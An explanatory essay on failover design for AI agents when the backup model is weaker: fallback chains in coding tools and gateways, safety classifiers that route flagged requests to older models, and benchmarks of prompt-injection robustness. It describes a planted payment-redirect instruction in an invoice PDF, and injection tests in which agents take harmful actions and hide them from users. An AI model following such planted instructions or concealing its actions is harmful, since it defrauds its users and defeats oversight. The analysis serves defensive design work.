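# Should AI agents fail safe or fail operational when backup models are weaker?

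## Failing safe, failing operational and the two ways a backup can be weaker

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a payment system. Firms use agents to answer customers, write software and handle paperwork. The model usually runs on an outside provider's servers, and the agent's software must send it a new request at every step, so an outage at the provider or a refused request interrupts the agent mid-task. The agent can then stop, continue with a backup model, or continue with fewer permissions. Engineers who build railways, aircraft, cars and networks have long faced the same choice between failing safe and failing operational. A system fails safe if it responds to a fault by moving to a safe state, usually by stopping, and fails operational if it keeps performing its function. The choice is harder for agents because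 the backup is often weaker than the model it replaces.

### Agents, backups and fallback chains

A model only produces output, and the surrounding software turns some of that output into action. For example, the model emits a request to search a mailbox, the software runs the search and returns the result, and the model emits its next request. The permission set lists the tools and actions the agent may use and which of them need a person's approval first. It is normally part of the software rather than the model, so if an operator swaps the model, the permissions stay the same unless someone has arranged for them to change too.

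An agent's primary model is the one it normally runs on. A backup model takes over when the primary cannot or may not answer. This switch is called a failover, and a list of backups tried in order is a fallback chain. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes such a chain for agents that operate a solar telescope in China. Normally, a large remote model does the reasoning. If the network goes down, a smaller model on a computer at the station takes over. If that fails too, the telescope's original rule-based program takes over, and after that a human observer. The system switches away from the remote model after three failed calls in a row and switches back after one successful call. The builders had not yet benchmarked the smaller model, the first backup in the chain, because the station was still waiting for the hardware. Every command must pass separate safety checks before the telescope executes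 it.

### Safe states, and why "safe" is not always "off"

A railway signal is the classic fail-safe device. Current must flow through its control circuit to keep it green, so it turns red if a wire breaks or the power fails. The signal-system rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations require designers to build nearly every safety-related control circuit so that an interruption puts whatever it controls into its most restrictive condition. They also require that a dead lamp not make a signal look more permissive than it should. This works because a train stopped at a red signal is in little danger and can wait until someone comes.

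An airliner over the Atlantic has no red signal to drop to. In an early circular the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defined "continued safe flight and landing" as the ability to keep flying under control and land, with emergency procedures if need be, but without exceptional skill or strength from the pilot. (The vocabulary is loose here. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance, has a section on the "fail-safe design concept", though nobody proposes that the aircraft stop.)

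*Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, defines fail operational more strictly for car steering. The system must detect any first electronic fault and keep every primary function that safety depends on. The usual method is redundancy. Three computers calculate the same steering command, and if one result differs from the other two, the system cuts off the computer that produced it. Even a fail-operational design needs a safe state, because the car may have no spare left after that first fault. It then counts only as fail safe and must go to the safe state if another fault occurs.

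Redundancy also assumes that the backup fails independently of the primary. When one cause disables both, engineers call it a common-mode failure. For example, a power cut can disable two AI models in the same data center. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Assurance Criteria and Processes* for train control lists common-mode failure as a particular concern wherever two elements work together to ensure safety.

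A system in degraded mode is between full service and a stop. It keeps operating, but with reduced functions, performance or protections. A familiar example is a car's limp-home mode, in which the car restricts its own power after a fault and the driver goes slowly to a garage. The driver notices the change, but an agent that has lost some of its protections may look the same as before.

A safe state is one in which a system causes no unacceptable harm and can remain until someone intervenes. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, it can be the normal mode, a degraded mode or "off", as Becker and colleagues explain. Ships show why the definition has to be this broad. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Vital System Automation* rules, a burner valve typically fails closed, but the propulsion speed control stays as it is, presumably because a ship that suddenly loses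 propulsion can drift into something. A companion rule, *Failsafe*, requires designers to work out the state of least critical consequence for each system separately. When a ship's machinery transfers automatically to a required backup, an alarm must sound.

Security engineers say a system fails closed if, when a check breaks, it refuses everything the check would have examined, and fails open if it lets everything through. An electronic door lock fails closed if it stays locked in a power cut and fails open if it releases. Failing closed is not always safer, because a lock that releases lets people escape a fire, though it also lets burglars in. The US research organization MITRE lists failing open as a design flaw in its public catalog of software weaknesses. The entry, *CWE-636*, covers any product whose design makes it fall back, after an error, to a state less secure than other available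 options. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is for. An attack can overflow the switch's address table, and some switches then keep the network running by broadcasting every message to every machine, including the eavesdropper's.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm has an agent that reads incoming mail, updates supplier records and pays invoices. It can pay up to €5,000 without approval, and a manager signs off anything larger. On a Friday afternoon it starts a run of 60 invoices. It has paid 34 when its primary model stops responding. It has sent the bank the payment order for invoice 35 but has not yet marked that invoice as paid. The other 25 are untouched. One of them arrived with a PDF in which a fraudster has hidden an instruction for any AI system that reads it to send the money to a new account. This is a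 prompt injection, an instruction planted in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes.

A backup model is available and everyone agrees it is weaker. The trouble is that "weaker" has two meanings.

A backup model can be weaker in the sense of being less capable, so that it makes more mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. It might misread a decimal point, match an invoice to the wrong supplier, or pay invoice 35 a second time because it missed the significance of the pending order. These errors are more or less random, and ordinary accounting controls, such as duplicate checks and comparisons with last month's bill, catch a fair number of them.

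"Weaker" can also mean less robust, where robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended under attack or unusual input. A less robust model is easier to hijack. Once hijacked, it makes systematic errors, because the person who wrote the hidden text chooses where the money goes and will pick an amount below the approval limit.

The two weaknesses can have opposite effects on the risk of fraud, because the fraud succeeds only if the model follows the planted instruction and then manages to carry it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary follows one injection in 100 and always completes the task, while the backup follows ten in 100 but fails at half of them. The fraud then succeeds 1% of the time against the primary and 5% against the backup, even though the backup's errors halve its rate. Low capability gives more protection against harder crimes. Changing one account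 number is easy, so a poor model will manage it nearly as often as a good one. Searching the mailbox for passwords, logging in to a second system and hiding the evidence takes skill, so a less capable model is less useful to a criminal who needs all that done.

This also makes robustness harder to measure. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed in a given number of attempts. If a test counts only completed attacks, a model that goes along with an attack but bungles it will look more robust than it is.

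An operator also can't infer robustness from a model's size. A small model whose developer trained it hard against injections may resist them better than a large, older one without that training. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports a related result for broken tools, which is that greater scale does not bring fault tolerance. It studies agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. In two of its case studies, both with a 120-billion-parameter model, the agent met persistent access-denied errors and used up all its allowed turns retrying. Coping with broken tools is different from resisting attackers, so this doesn't settle how size relates to robustness, but it is a reason not to infer one good quality from another.

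### Three things the firm can do

The firm can have the agent stop making payments, record how far it got and alert someone. Twenty-five suppliers then wait for their money, and invoice 35 stays unresolved until a person checks with the bank. If nobody reads the alert before Monday, the invoice stays unresolved all weekend.

The firm can fail over to the backup with the permission set unchanged. The backup then receives the next request along with the history of the run, sorts out invoice 35 and pays the rest. If it follows the hidden text, it pays the doctored invoice too. The suppliers don't notice anything, and quite possibly the firm doesn't either.

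It can also let the backup run with fewer permissions. The backup keeps reading mail and matching invoices to orders, but it only drafts payments, and a person releases them. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, proposes similar restrictions, such as read-only or search-only modes. It applies them in response to unsafe or anomalous behavior, so using them when a model becomes unavailable extends the idea. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of many agents, directly covers the loss of a provider. Its degraded profiles include simple local rules in place of a remote model, fewer capabilities during an incident, and human review. The software also records the degraded mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. The design leaves the choice to local policy, so a customer-support assistant may give a limited answer while a safety-critical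 controller may halt. For the invoice agent, restricting the backup means that someone has to spend Friday evening approving 25 drafts before the suppliers can be paid.

### The case for carrying on

Salesforce, a business-software company that sells agents under the name Agentforce, makes the commercial argument for continuity. An agent that relies on a single provider goes down whenever that provider does, and Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* puts outages of large language models at one or two a quarter or more. Customers don't distinguish between a model that is down and an agent that is broken, so an outage blocks their task and also makes them doubt the whole product. Jayesh Govindarajan, a Salesforce executive, argues that "model-level volatility is no excuse for system-level fragility." The company reports 99.99% availability with automatic failover, or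 less than an hour of downtime a year.

American Banker's *Banking on a single cloud platform* classes the Amazon cloud disruption of December 2021, Microsoft's in 2023 and the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 as business continuity failures, not just IT issues. The CrowdStrike update halted operations at some of the largest banks.

Salesforce's backup is not weaker, because Agentforce fails over from OpenAI to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Capability and robustness should both carry over, as would any defect in the model itself. The availability figure applies to this setup. Salesforce plans to add other providers, after which the backup may be a different model with different weaknesses.

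The argument can still hold after that change. Most invoices are genuine and most are routine, so a less capable model will still pay nearly all of them correctly. If outages are short and happen a few times a year, the backup handles a small fraction of the firm's payments, and a fraudster's message would have to be in the queue during an outage to reach it. Halting is also risky because it can leave work half done, as with invoice 35. Without the backup, a tired clerk would realistically be keying in 25 payments at six o'clock, and the clerk can also fall for a fake invoice.

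A service can continue without the agent keeping all its powers. Sardana (2026), in *Mission-Critical AI*, measures reliability by continuity of service rather than the absence of failure, yet proposes reducing an AI system's autonomy, reverting to fixed rules or handing control back to people when the system becomes uncertain.

### The case for stopping

In *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, Sandle (2026) argued in October that resilience in banking now requires more than keeping the model accurate. Sandle considers it a larger engineering problem to keep AI systems under control when the infrastructure around them breaks, and wants "fail safe" to become a design principle.

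For the payment run, the plainest reason to fail safe is that a wrong payment could lose the firm much more than a late one. A late payment means an apology and perhaps a fee, while money sent to a fraudster on Friday may be unrecoverable by Monday. The firm gave the agent its €5,000 limit based on the primary model's record. The backup has no such record, yet a failover gives it the same limit while staff are busy with the outage.

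People may also not notice the change. A product that drops to a less secure state takes on all the weaknesses of that state, and MITRE warns that, at the least, this gives administrators a false sense of security. MITRE attributes the flaw to a desire to "fail functional" and reduce administration and support costs, and seamless failover is sold for similar reasons.

Successful completion can hide the loss too. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file and verify an authorization before uploading it. When the scanning service goes down, the agent might find another scanner, or it might upload the file without an equivalent check. The file arrives either way, so a log of finished tasks won't show which route the agent took. The invoice agent could likewise lose its check on new bank details and still report 60 invoices paid.

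Damage of this kind can also grow while the agent keeps acting. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an unexpected action taken in pursuit of an assigned goal can create vulnerabilities that are hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound as the agent continues to act within a bank's systems. If the backup writes the fraudster's account number into the supplier's record, next month's payment also goes to the fraudster, even if the primary model is running again by then.

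Failing safe by stopping requires a way to stop the model. The figure in Crosman's (2026) *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* comes from a study by the information-services company Wolters Kluwer. A bank without a kill switch keeps running its model by default, whether or not anyone there has weighed the risk.

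## What makes an agent switch to a backup model

In the invoice example the primary model stopped responding, but other events can also trigger a failover. A provider can reject a request because the customer has sent too many, the input is too long, or the request raises safety concerns. It can also retire the model. The agent's software has to work out which of these happened from an error code, a lack of response or, after a safety block, a reply marked as a success. Products differ considerably in what they do next.

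### Outages and overload

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called fallbackModel that holds a fallback chain. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains the rules. If the primary model is overloaded or unavailable, or the server returns another error that retrying won't fix, Claude Code sends the request to the first backup, then to the next if that one fails too. It ignores any backups after the third. It shows the user a notice when it switches. The switch lasts for one turn, meaning the work the agent does in response to a single message, and the next message goes to the primary again. But an agent that works on one instruction for two hours may finish the whole job on the backup.

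Failed logins, billing problems, rate limits, oversized requests and broken network connections never cause a switch, presumably because a second Anthropic model would not help a customer with an unpaid bill or a dead connection.

Claude Code doesn't check the chain of backup models when it starts or show it on its status screen. The first visible sign of the chain is a notice during an outage, so that is when a team finds out if someone put the wrong model in it. The chain also covers subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for parts of a task. Before version 2.1.247, the same failure ended the subagent, but Anthropic has changed this so that the subagent carries on with a backup model.

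LiteLLM is gateway software that sits between an application and several model providers. It has separate fallbacks for inputs that are too long, requests refused on policy grounds, and all other errors, including outages. LiteLLM retries first and switches only when the retries run out. In one example configuration in LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the gateway retries three times, gives up on any call that takes longer than ten seconds, and stops using a model for 30 seconds after more than three failures. Counting slow calls as failures may suit a chatbot, but it would switch an agent to its backup whenever the primary needed more than ten seconds for a hard problem.

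LiteLLM's logs record which model the application asked for and how many fallbacks the gateway attempted. Users don't see this information unless the developer shows it to them.

### Rate limits

Providers limit how much a customer can send per minute and return an error, usually code 429, for anything above that limit. Whether this error makes an agent switch to a backup model depends on the software. Claude Code stays with the primary model and follows its normal retry rules. LiteLLM treats a rate limit as a general error and switches to the backup after its retries run out. Anthropic's API returns the error for the developer to handle, even if the developer has named backup models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* reserves those models for safety blocks.

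When an agent hits a per-minute cap, waiting is often better than switching to the backup, because the primary model still works and the cap soon clears. A payment run, for example, can be delayed by a minute.

The backup also needn't be weaker. LiteLLM describes a setup for OpenAI's Flex service, a tier for work that can tolerate delays. After two failed retries, the gateway sends the request to the same model on the standard tier, which costs more but doesn't reduce quality. However, if the application's own request specifies Flex, that setting can carry over to the backup attempt, so both attempts go to the tier that has run out of capacity. Testing the backup alone wouldn't reveal this small common-mode failure.

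### Retired and withdrawn models

Providers retire old models on announced dates. Claude Code shows a warning at startup if the selected model has a retirement date or if it automatically replaces that model with a newer version. Unattended scripts get the warning only if they use plain-text output. Claude Code suppresses it in the structured formats that other programs read, so developers have to check the usage data returned with the result to see which model ran. Unattended agents are therefore the most likely to change models without anyone noticing.

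A model can also change because its name is an alias. "Sonnet" currently refers to Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's API, but to Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A chain that lists "sonnet" as its backup therefore uses a different model depending on where the agent runs, and Anthropic updates the aliases over time. An operator who has tested a particular backup can pin its exact version, but then has to replace it when it retires. Until the operator does, Claude Code skips the retired entry and tries the next.

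Some model withdrawals are unscheduled. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on June 9, 2026. Access ended on June 12 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes an apology for the disruption and a later notice that access was restored. The suspension also covered Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same underlying model, so a customer with access to both could not have used one as a backup for the other.

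### Inputs that are too long

An agent may switch to a backup when its input exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Agents run into this limit because the history of the task grows with every step. LiteLLM can compare the input with the limit before the call if the operator has turned that check on. Otherwise it sends the request and finds out only when the provider rejects it. LiteLLM then tries the backups listed for long inputs. If none of them accepts the request, it returns an error without trying the general backups.

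For this trigger, the operator wants a backup with a larger context window, and LiteLLM's example switches from a small model to larger ones. The backup may well be stronger than the primary, though probably slower and more expensive.

An oversized request never makes Claude Code switch models. Claude Code keeps long conversations within the context limit by having a model summarize them, a step called compaction. If the primary model fails during compaction, Claude Code uses a backup only if the backup's context window is at least as large, because a backup with a smaller window would cut off part of the conversation before summarizing it. If every backup has a smaller window, the user sees the original error and can retry. Stopping is clearly right for the invoice agent, because the missing part could be the record of the 34 payments already made, and a backup without that record might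 make them again.

### Refusals and safety blocks

A model can decline a request in its own words. Anthropic's developer documentation lists this as a standard text response, so to the agent's software "I can't help with that" looks like any other answer. Failover starts only if the developer has written something to recognize it. (The launch-day guide for Fable 5 described this differently: Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, wrote that both a model's own refusal and an outside block arrive with a refusal code.)

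The outside block comes from a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from responding. Anthropic's API reports the block with status code 200, the web's code for success. The response has the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and the answer may be empty. Failover software that checks only for error codes will miss the block, and the agent might then treat the empty answer as the result of the step and carry on.

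LiteLLM's fallback for policy refusals recognizes these errors from different providers and sends the request to a model the operator has chosen, such as an Anthropic model after an OpenAI model on Azure refuses. This is reasonable for false alarms, since a hospital's software shouldn't stop because one provider's filter blocks a question about poisons. But the fallback also resends requests that the first provider was right to refuse, because it detects only the refusal, not whether it was justified. Anthropic's built-in fallback is narrower. A developer may name up to three backups, and each must be on Anthropic's list of permitted targets for the model that declined. Developers who write their own retry can send the request to any model they choose.

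### How Anthropic's safety fallback works

Anthropic introduced its safety fallback with Fable 5. The company wanted to release the model but judged that its skills in hacking and biology could help someone cause serious damage. The launch post describes classifiers that stop Fable 5 from answering flagged requests and send them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model. Several later models work the same way. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check on Opus 5, in which a probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and a second model checks whatever the probe flags.

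The classifiers scan everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected services. Text that the user never typed, including text written by an attacker, can therefore trigger a switch to the backup model.

In Claude Code, the backup depends on the topic and on which model declined:

| Model that declined | Cybersecurity request | Biology request |
|---|---|---|
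| Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Refusal |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 answers | Refusal |

Two rows of this table can apply in one session when a biologist starts on Fable 5.1. The first flagged question moves the session to Opus 5. The next question may trigger Opus 5's biology classifier, and because there is no backup model for questions flagged there, it would be refused.

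Two other categories concern Anthropic's competitors. On Opus 5.5, requests to help develop frontier language models, the most capable ones, fall back to Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. On both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, which could help someone train a copy, without switching to a backup. The newest model, Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, retains strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

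Anthropic's apps switch models automatically by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the backup until the user switches back, whereas Claude Code switches for only one turn after an outage.

Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again or send it to the weaker model. When Claude Code runs without an interactive screen, nobody is there to choose, so the flagged request ends the turn with a refusal. A subagent can't pause either. It fails, and the main agent receives the error and decides what to do about the unfinished work. Before version 2.1.318, a subagent would switch to a backup model if one was available,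 even if the user had asked to be consulted each time.

On the API, by contrast, a flagged request stops unless the developer has opted in to a fallback. Bricken and colleagues stress that the developer must opt in on every request, because there is no account-wide setting. Retry buttons and the steps that follow a tool call often build their own requests, and developers can easily forget the setting in one of them. An agent with that mistake would continue on the backup after a safety block at one step but stop after an identical block at the next. If several agents share a session, only the one that received the refusal switches to the backup.

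The API also doesn't attempt the fallback if Opus 4.8, the backup, is overloaded or over its rate limit. Instead, it returns the original refusal, along with the name of a model to try directly. Heavy demand can therefore stop a system that would normally continue. Anthropic advises customers to allow enough capacity on the backup for the refusals they expect.

### How often the safety fallback happens

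At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. This average is a poor guide for an individual agent, because flagged topics cluster in certain kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, so the score reflected another model's work. The UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, described in *Fallbacks*, can retry declined requests on backup models and records which model produced each answer.

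The same problem can occur in ordinary coding. Claude Code's first request includes background such as project notes and the state of the code repository. If the repository contains security or biology material, that alone can trip a classifier, even if the user hasn't asked for anything unusual.

Biology was the worst area for fallbacks at first, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly stay with Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design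 still go to Opus 5. Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic's billing rules give a rough idea of where false positives remain. Anthropic charges for pre-output refusals in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction because it measures few false positives in those areas. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals, which suggests that more of those are mistakes.

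### What Anthropic told users in June 2026

Anthropic disclosed the switch to Opus 4.8 for most flagged requests from the day Fable 5 launched, though later press reports of a hidden downgrade can suggest otherwise. The launch post of June 9 named three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. It promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead.

A fourth safeguard applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic described it only in the system card, a 319-page safety document published the same day as the launch post. The company has since replaced that passage, but the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) copied it on June 10. Anthropic originally wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". Instead, Anthropic would make Fable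 5 less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed, in a place where few customers would look, but did not disclose when it was acting. The hidden safeguard put the model in a degraded mode rather than failing over to another model, although Constellation Research described the backlash as a reaction to the switch to Opus 4.8. An agent's software could not have reacted to the safeguard, since there was no error, no refusal code and no change in the model's name.

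Researchers and developers objected within hours. Their central complaint, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, was that a tool should either do what someone asks or admit that it won't. Anthropic apologized and reversed the policy. Its explanation for hiding the safeguard, which Willison reproduced on June 11, was that people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could be narrower and ship sooner with few false positives. The argument has some merit against a determined adversary, but an invisible safeguard leaves honest customers unable to tell it from a bad answer, and Anthropic itself concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the June 11 change, after which flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back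 to an Opus model, like other flagged requests.

Even the announced fallbacks were more visible to some people than to others. At launch, if a developer had turned on the API's fallback and the block came before any output, a streamed answer began with Opus 4.8's text, with no event marking the switch, though the usage record at the end showed it. Anthropic's current API puts a marker at the start of such an answer.

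### Opposite reasons for choosing a weaker model

Claude Code's fallback chain and Anthropic's safety fallback both send a request to another model after the first one fails to answer it. In an outage, the operator accepts a weaker model because a stronger one isn't available, whereas in a safety block Anthropic chooses a weaker model on purpose while the stronger one is still running. When Fable 5 declines a biology request, the company wants Opus 5 to answer because Opus 5 "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user".

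The choice of backup depends on why the agent is switching. If an outage takes down Fable 5.1, a team running an agent on it would probably want Opus 5.5, the strongest Opus model, as the backup. After a cybersecurity flag, Anthropic skips Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 and uses Opus 4.8, so a single ordered list of backups can't cover both cases. A gateway that treats every refusal as an outage sends flagged requests to the most capable model still running, which undoes Anthropic's safety choice.

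A safety fallback is also a compromise between blocking a flagged request and letting the stronger model answer it. In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when it was set to block flagged requests and had no backup. With the backup, its cybersecurity results are similar to those of Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. That may be true of the most dangerous requests, but a malicious user still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 can give within its own safeguards. Anthropic accepts this because most people who trigger the classifiers mean no harm and would rather have a decent answer than none.

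That reasoning is about a user who might misuse the model, but the invoice agent's user is trustworthy and the risk comes from its inbox. Suppose one of its suppliers is a security firm that bills for penetration testing (attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find vulnerabilities). If the report attached to its invoice trips the cybersecurity classifier, Opus 4.8 may take over the rest of the payment run. Anthropic picked Opus 4.8 for that role because it is worse at hacking, which is very little evidence of whether it will notice a fraudster's instructions in the next PDF.

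## How robust backup models are against prompt injection

Opus 4.8 is less resistant to planted instructions than Opus 5, which is a concern for an agent that falls back to it. Anthropic measures this resistance separately from hacking skill. When professional attackers hid instructions in web pages, 31.5% of their attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (July 2026). Both figures are for the models without the filters that Anthropic's products add. Against a different set of attacks, the success rates were 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. These rates depend on who attacked, how often, in what setting and what counted as a success, so they mean little without those details.

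### How an injection test works

Injections like the one in the fraudster's PDF are indirect, because they don't come from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition to find such attacks. Each of their scenarios has a harmless task, a place where the attacker can put text, a harmful action the attacker wants, and criteria for success. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. To win, the attacker must get the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

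The contestants knew more than a real attacker usually would. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, whereas a fraudster who writes to the invoice agent has to guess which tools it has. But they got only one message per attempt and couldn't build on the agent's reply, though they could rewrite the text and try again as often as they liked.

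Most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model then checked whether the agent's final reply concealed this from the user. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only that reply. But the published rates are too low for a firm worried about losing money, since a payment to a fraudster is a loss even if the agent reports it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%.

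### The public competition

The competition drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. The organizers hid the models' names so that contestants couldn't target a particular company. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues then checked whether more capable models were more robust, measuring capability with a set of very hard science questions called GPQA Diamond. Attacks tended to succeed less often against more capable models, but the correlation was weak (-0.31). With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and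 4.8% against Kimi.

The link between capability and robustness looked clearer within one company's range. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against the smallest, Haiku 4.5. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. But training a model to resist injections doesn't guarantee robustness. Meta's SecAlign-70B comes from a line of research on such training, yet it was still in the generally weaker group of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

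The most worrying result for failover comes from replaying successful attacks against other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model in the competition, at rates from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, though they often worked on other vulnerable models. A strong primary model may therefore have ignored dozens of planted instructions over the months, in emails that are still in the mailbox. If a weaker backup searches that mailbox during an outage, it will read the same instructions, and the firm's clean record with the primary is no evidence of how the backup will react.

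### Two tests that rank the same models in opposite order

Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, has since built a benchmark from 28 newer scenarios. They cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The attackers try to steal or destroy data, take over systems or move money. The version in Anthropic's Opus 5 card uses 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. The main measure is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

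Opus 5 was the most robust model by that measure, at 2.0%. Mythos 5 followed at 2.6%, Opus 4.8 at 5.5% and Sonnet 5, a cheaper Claude model, at 5.9%. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, scored 16.5%. Anthropic ran the comparison, but the set-up doesn't obviously favor its own models, because it tested Claude without extra safeguards and tested rivals through their public services, which may have included them.

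OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family is more interesting for anyone choosing a backup, because it comes in three grades. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. A team that runs its agent on Sol might naturally list Terra and Luna as backups. On Gray Swan's attacks, each step down that list is a step towards weaker resistance. OpenAI's own indirect tests, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports, give the opposite order:

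| Model | Gray Swan's attacks: at least one success in 15 attempts | OpenAI's attacks: average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Human contestants wrote the attacks behind Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI's tests instead use GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained by rewarding it for finding prompts that make other models break their instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in OpenAI's copy of the competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also tricked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into offering an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents.

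However, OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so its test measures resistance to a kind of attack the models were trained against. The training clearly helped against some tricks. Planting text that imitates the model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol. Yet on Gray Swan's attacks, Sol did hardly better than its predecessor GPT-5.5, which scored 20.8%. If Luna learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks as well as Sol did but generalized less from them, it would do well on OpenAI's test and badly on Gray Swan's. That is a guess, and neither company has published an explanation of the reversal.

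The gaps also differ greatly in size. OpenAI's three figures are within one percentage point of each other, while Luna's score on Gray Swan's benchmark is more than twice Sol's. The two columns count different things, which alone can change the ranking.

### What repeated attempts do to the numbers

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independent of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 - *p*, the chance that 15 in a row fail is (1 - *p*)^15, and so the chance of at least one success is 1 - (1 - *p*)^15. Anthropic's card gives the single-attempt rate for three models, which makes it possible to compare the formula with the measured results:

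| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than they would be if the attempts were independent and had the same chance of success. The most likely reason is that the published rate is an average over scenarios that differ a lot. Fourteen more attempts add nothing in a scenario where the model never follows the injected instructions, and when it often follows them, the attacker usually succeeds early and the later attempts are redundant.

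A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one attempt in seven succeeds against Sol in 22% of the scenarios and none succeeds in the rest. The attack success rate would then be 3.1% for a single attempt and 19.8% for 15 attempts, almost exactly the measured figures. The real pattern is surely messier, but in this example no operator faces the 20% risk that the benchmark reports. The risk of a successful attack within 15 attempts is 90% for operators whose agent resembles one of the weak scenarios and zero for the others.

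Anthropic's results contain an example of such clustering. In its test of agents that operate a computer through the screen, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking on, all in the same scenario. The overall success rate was 0.54%, but it was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

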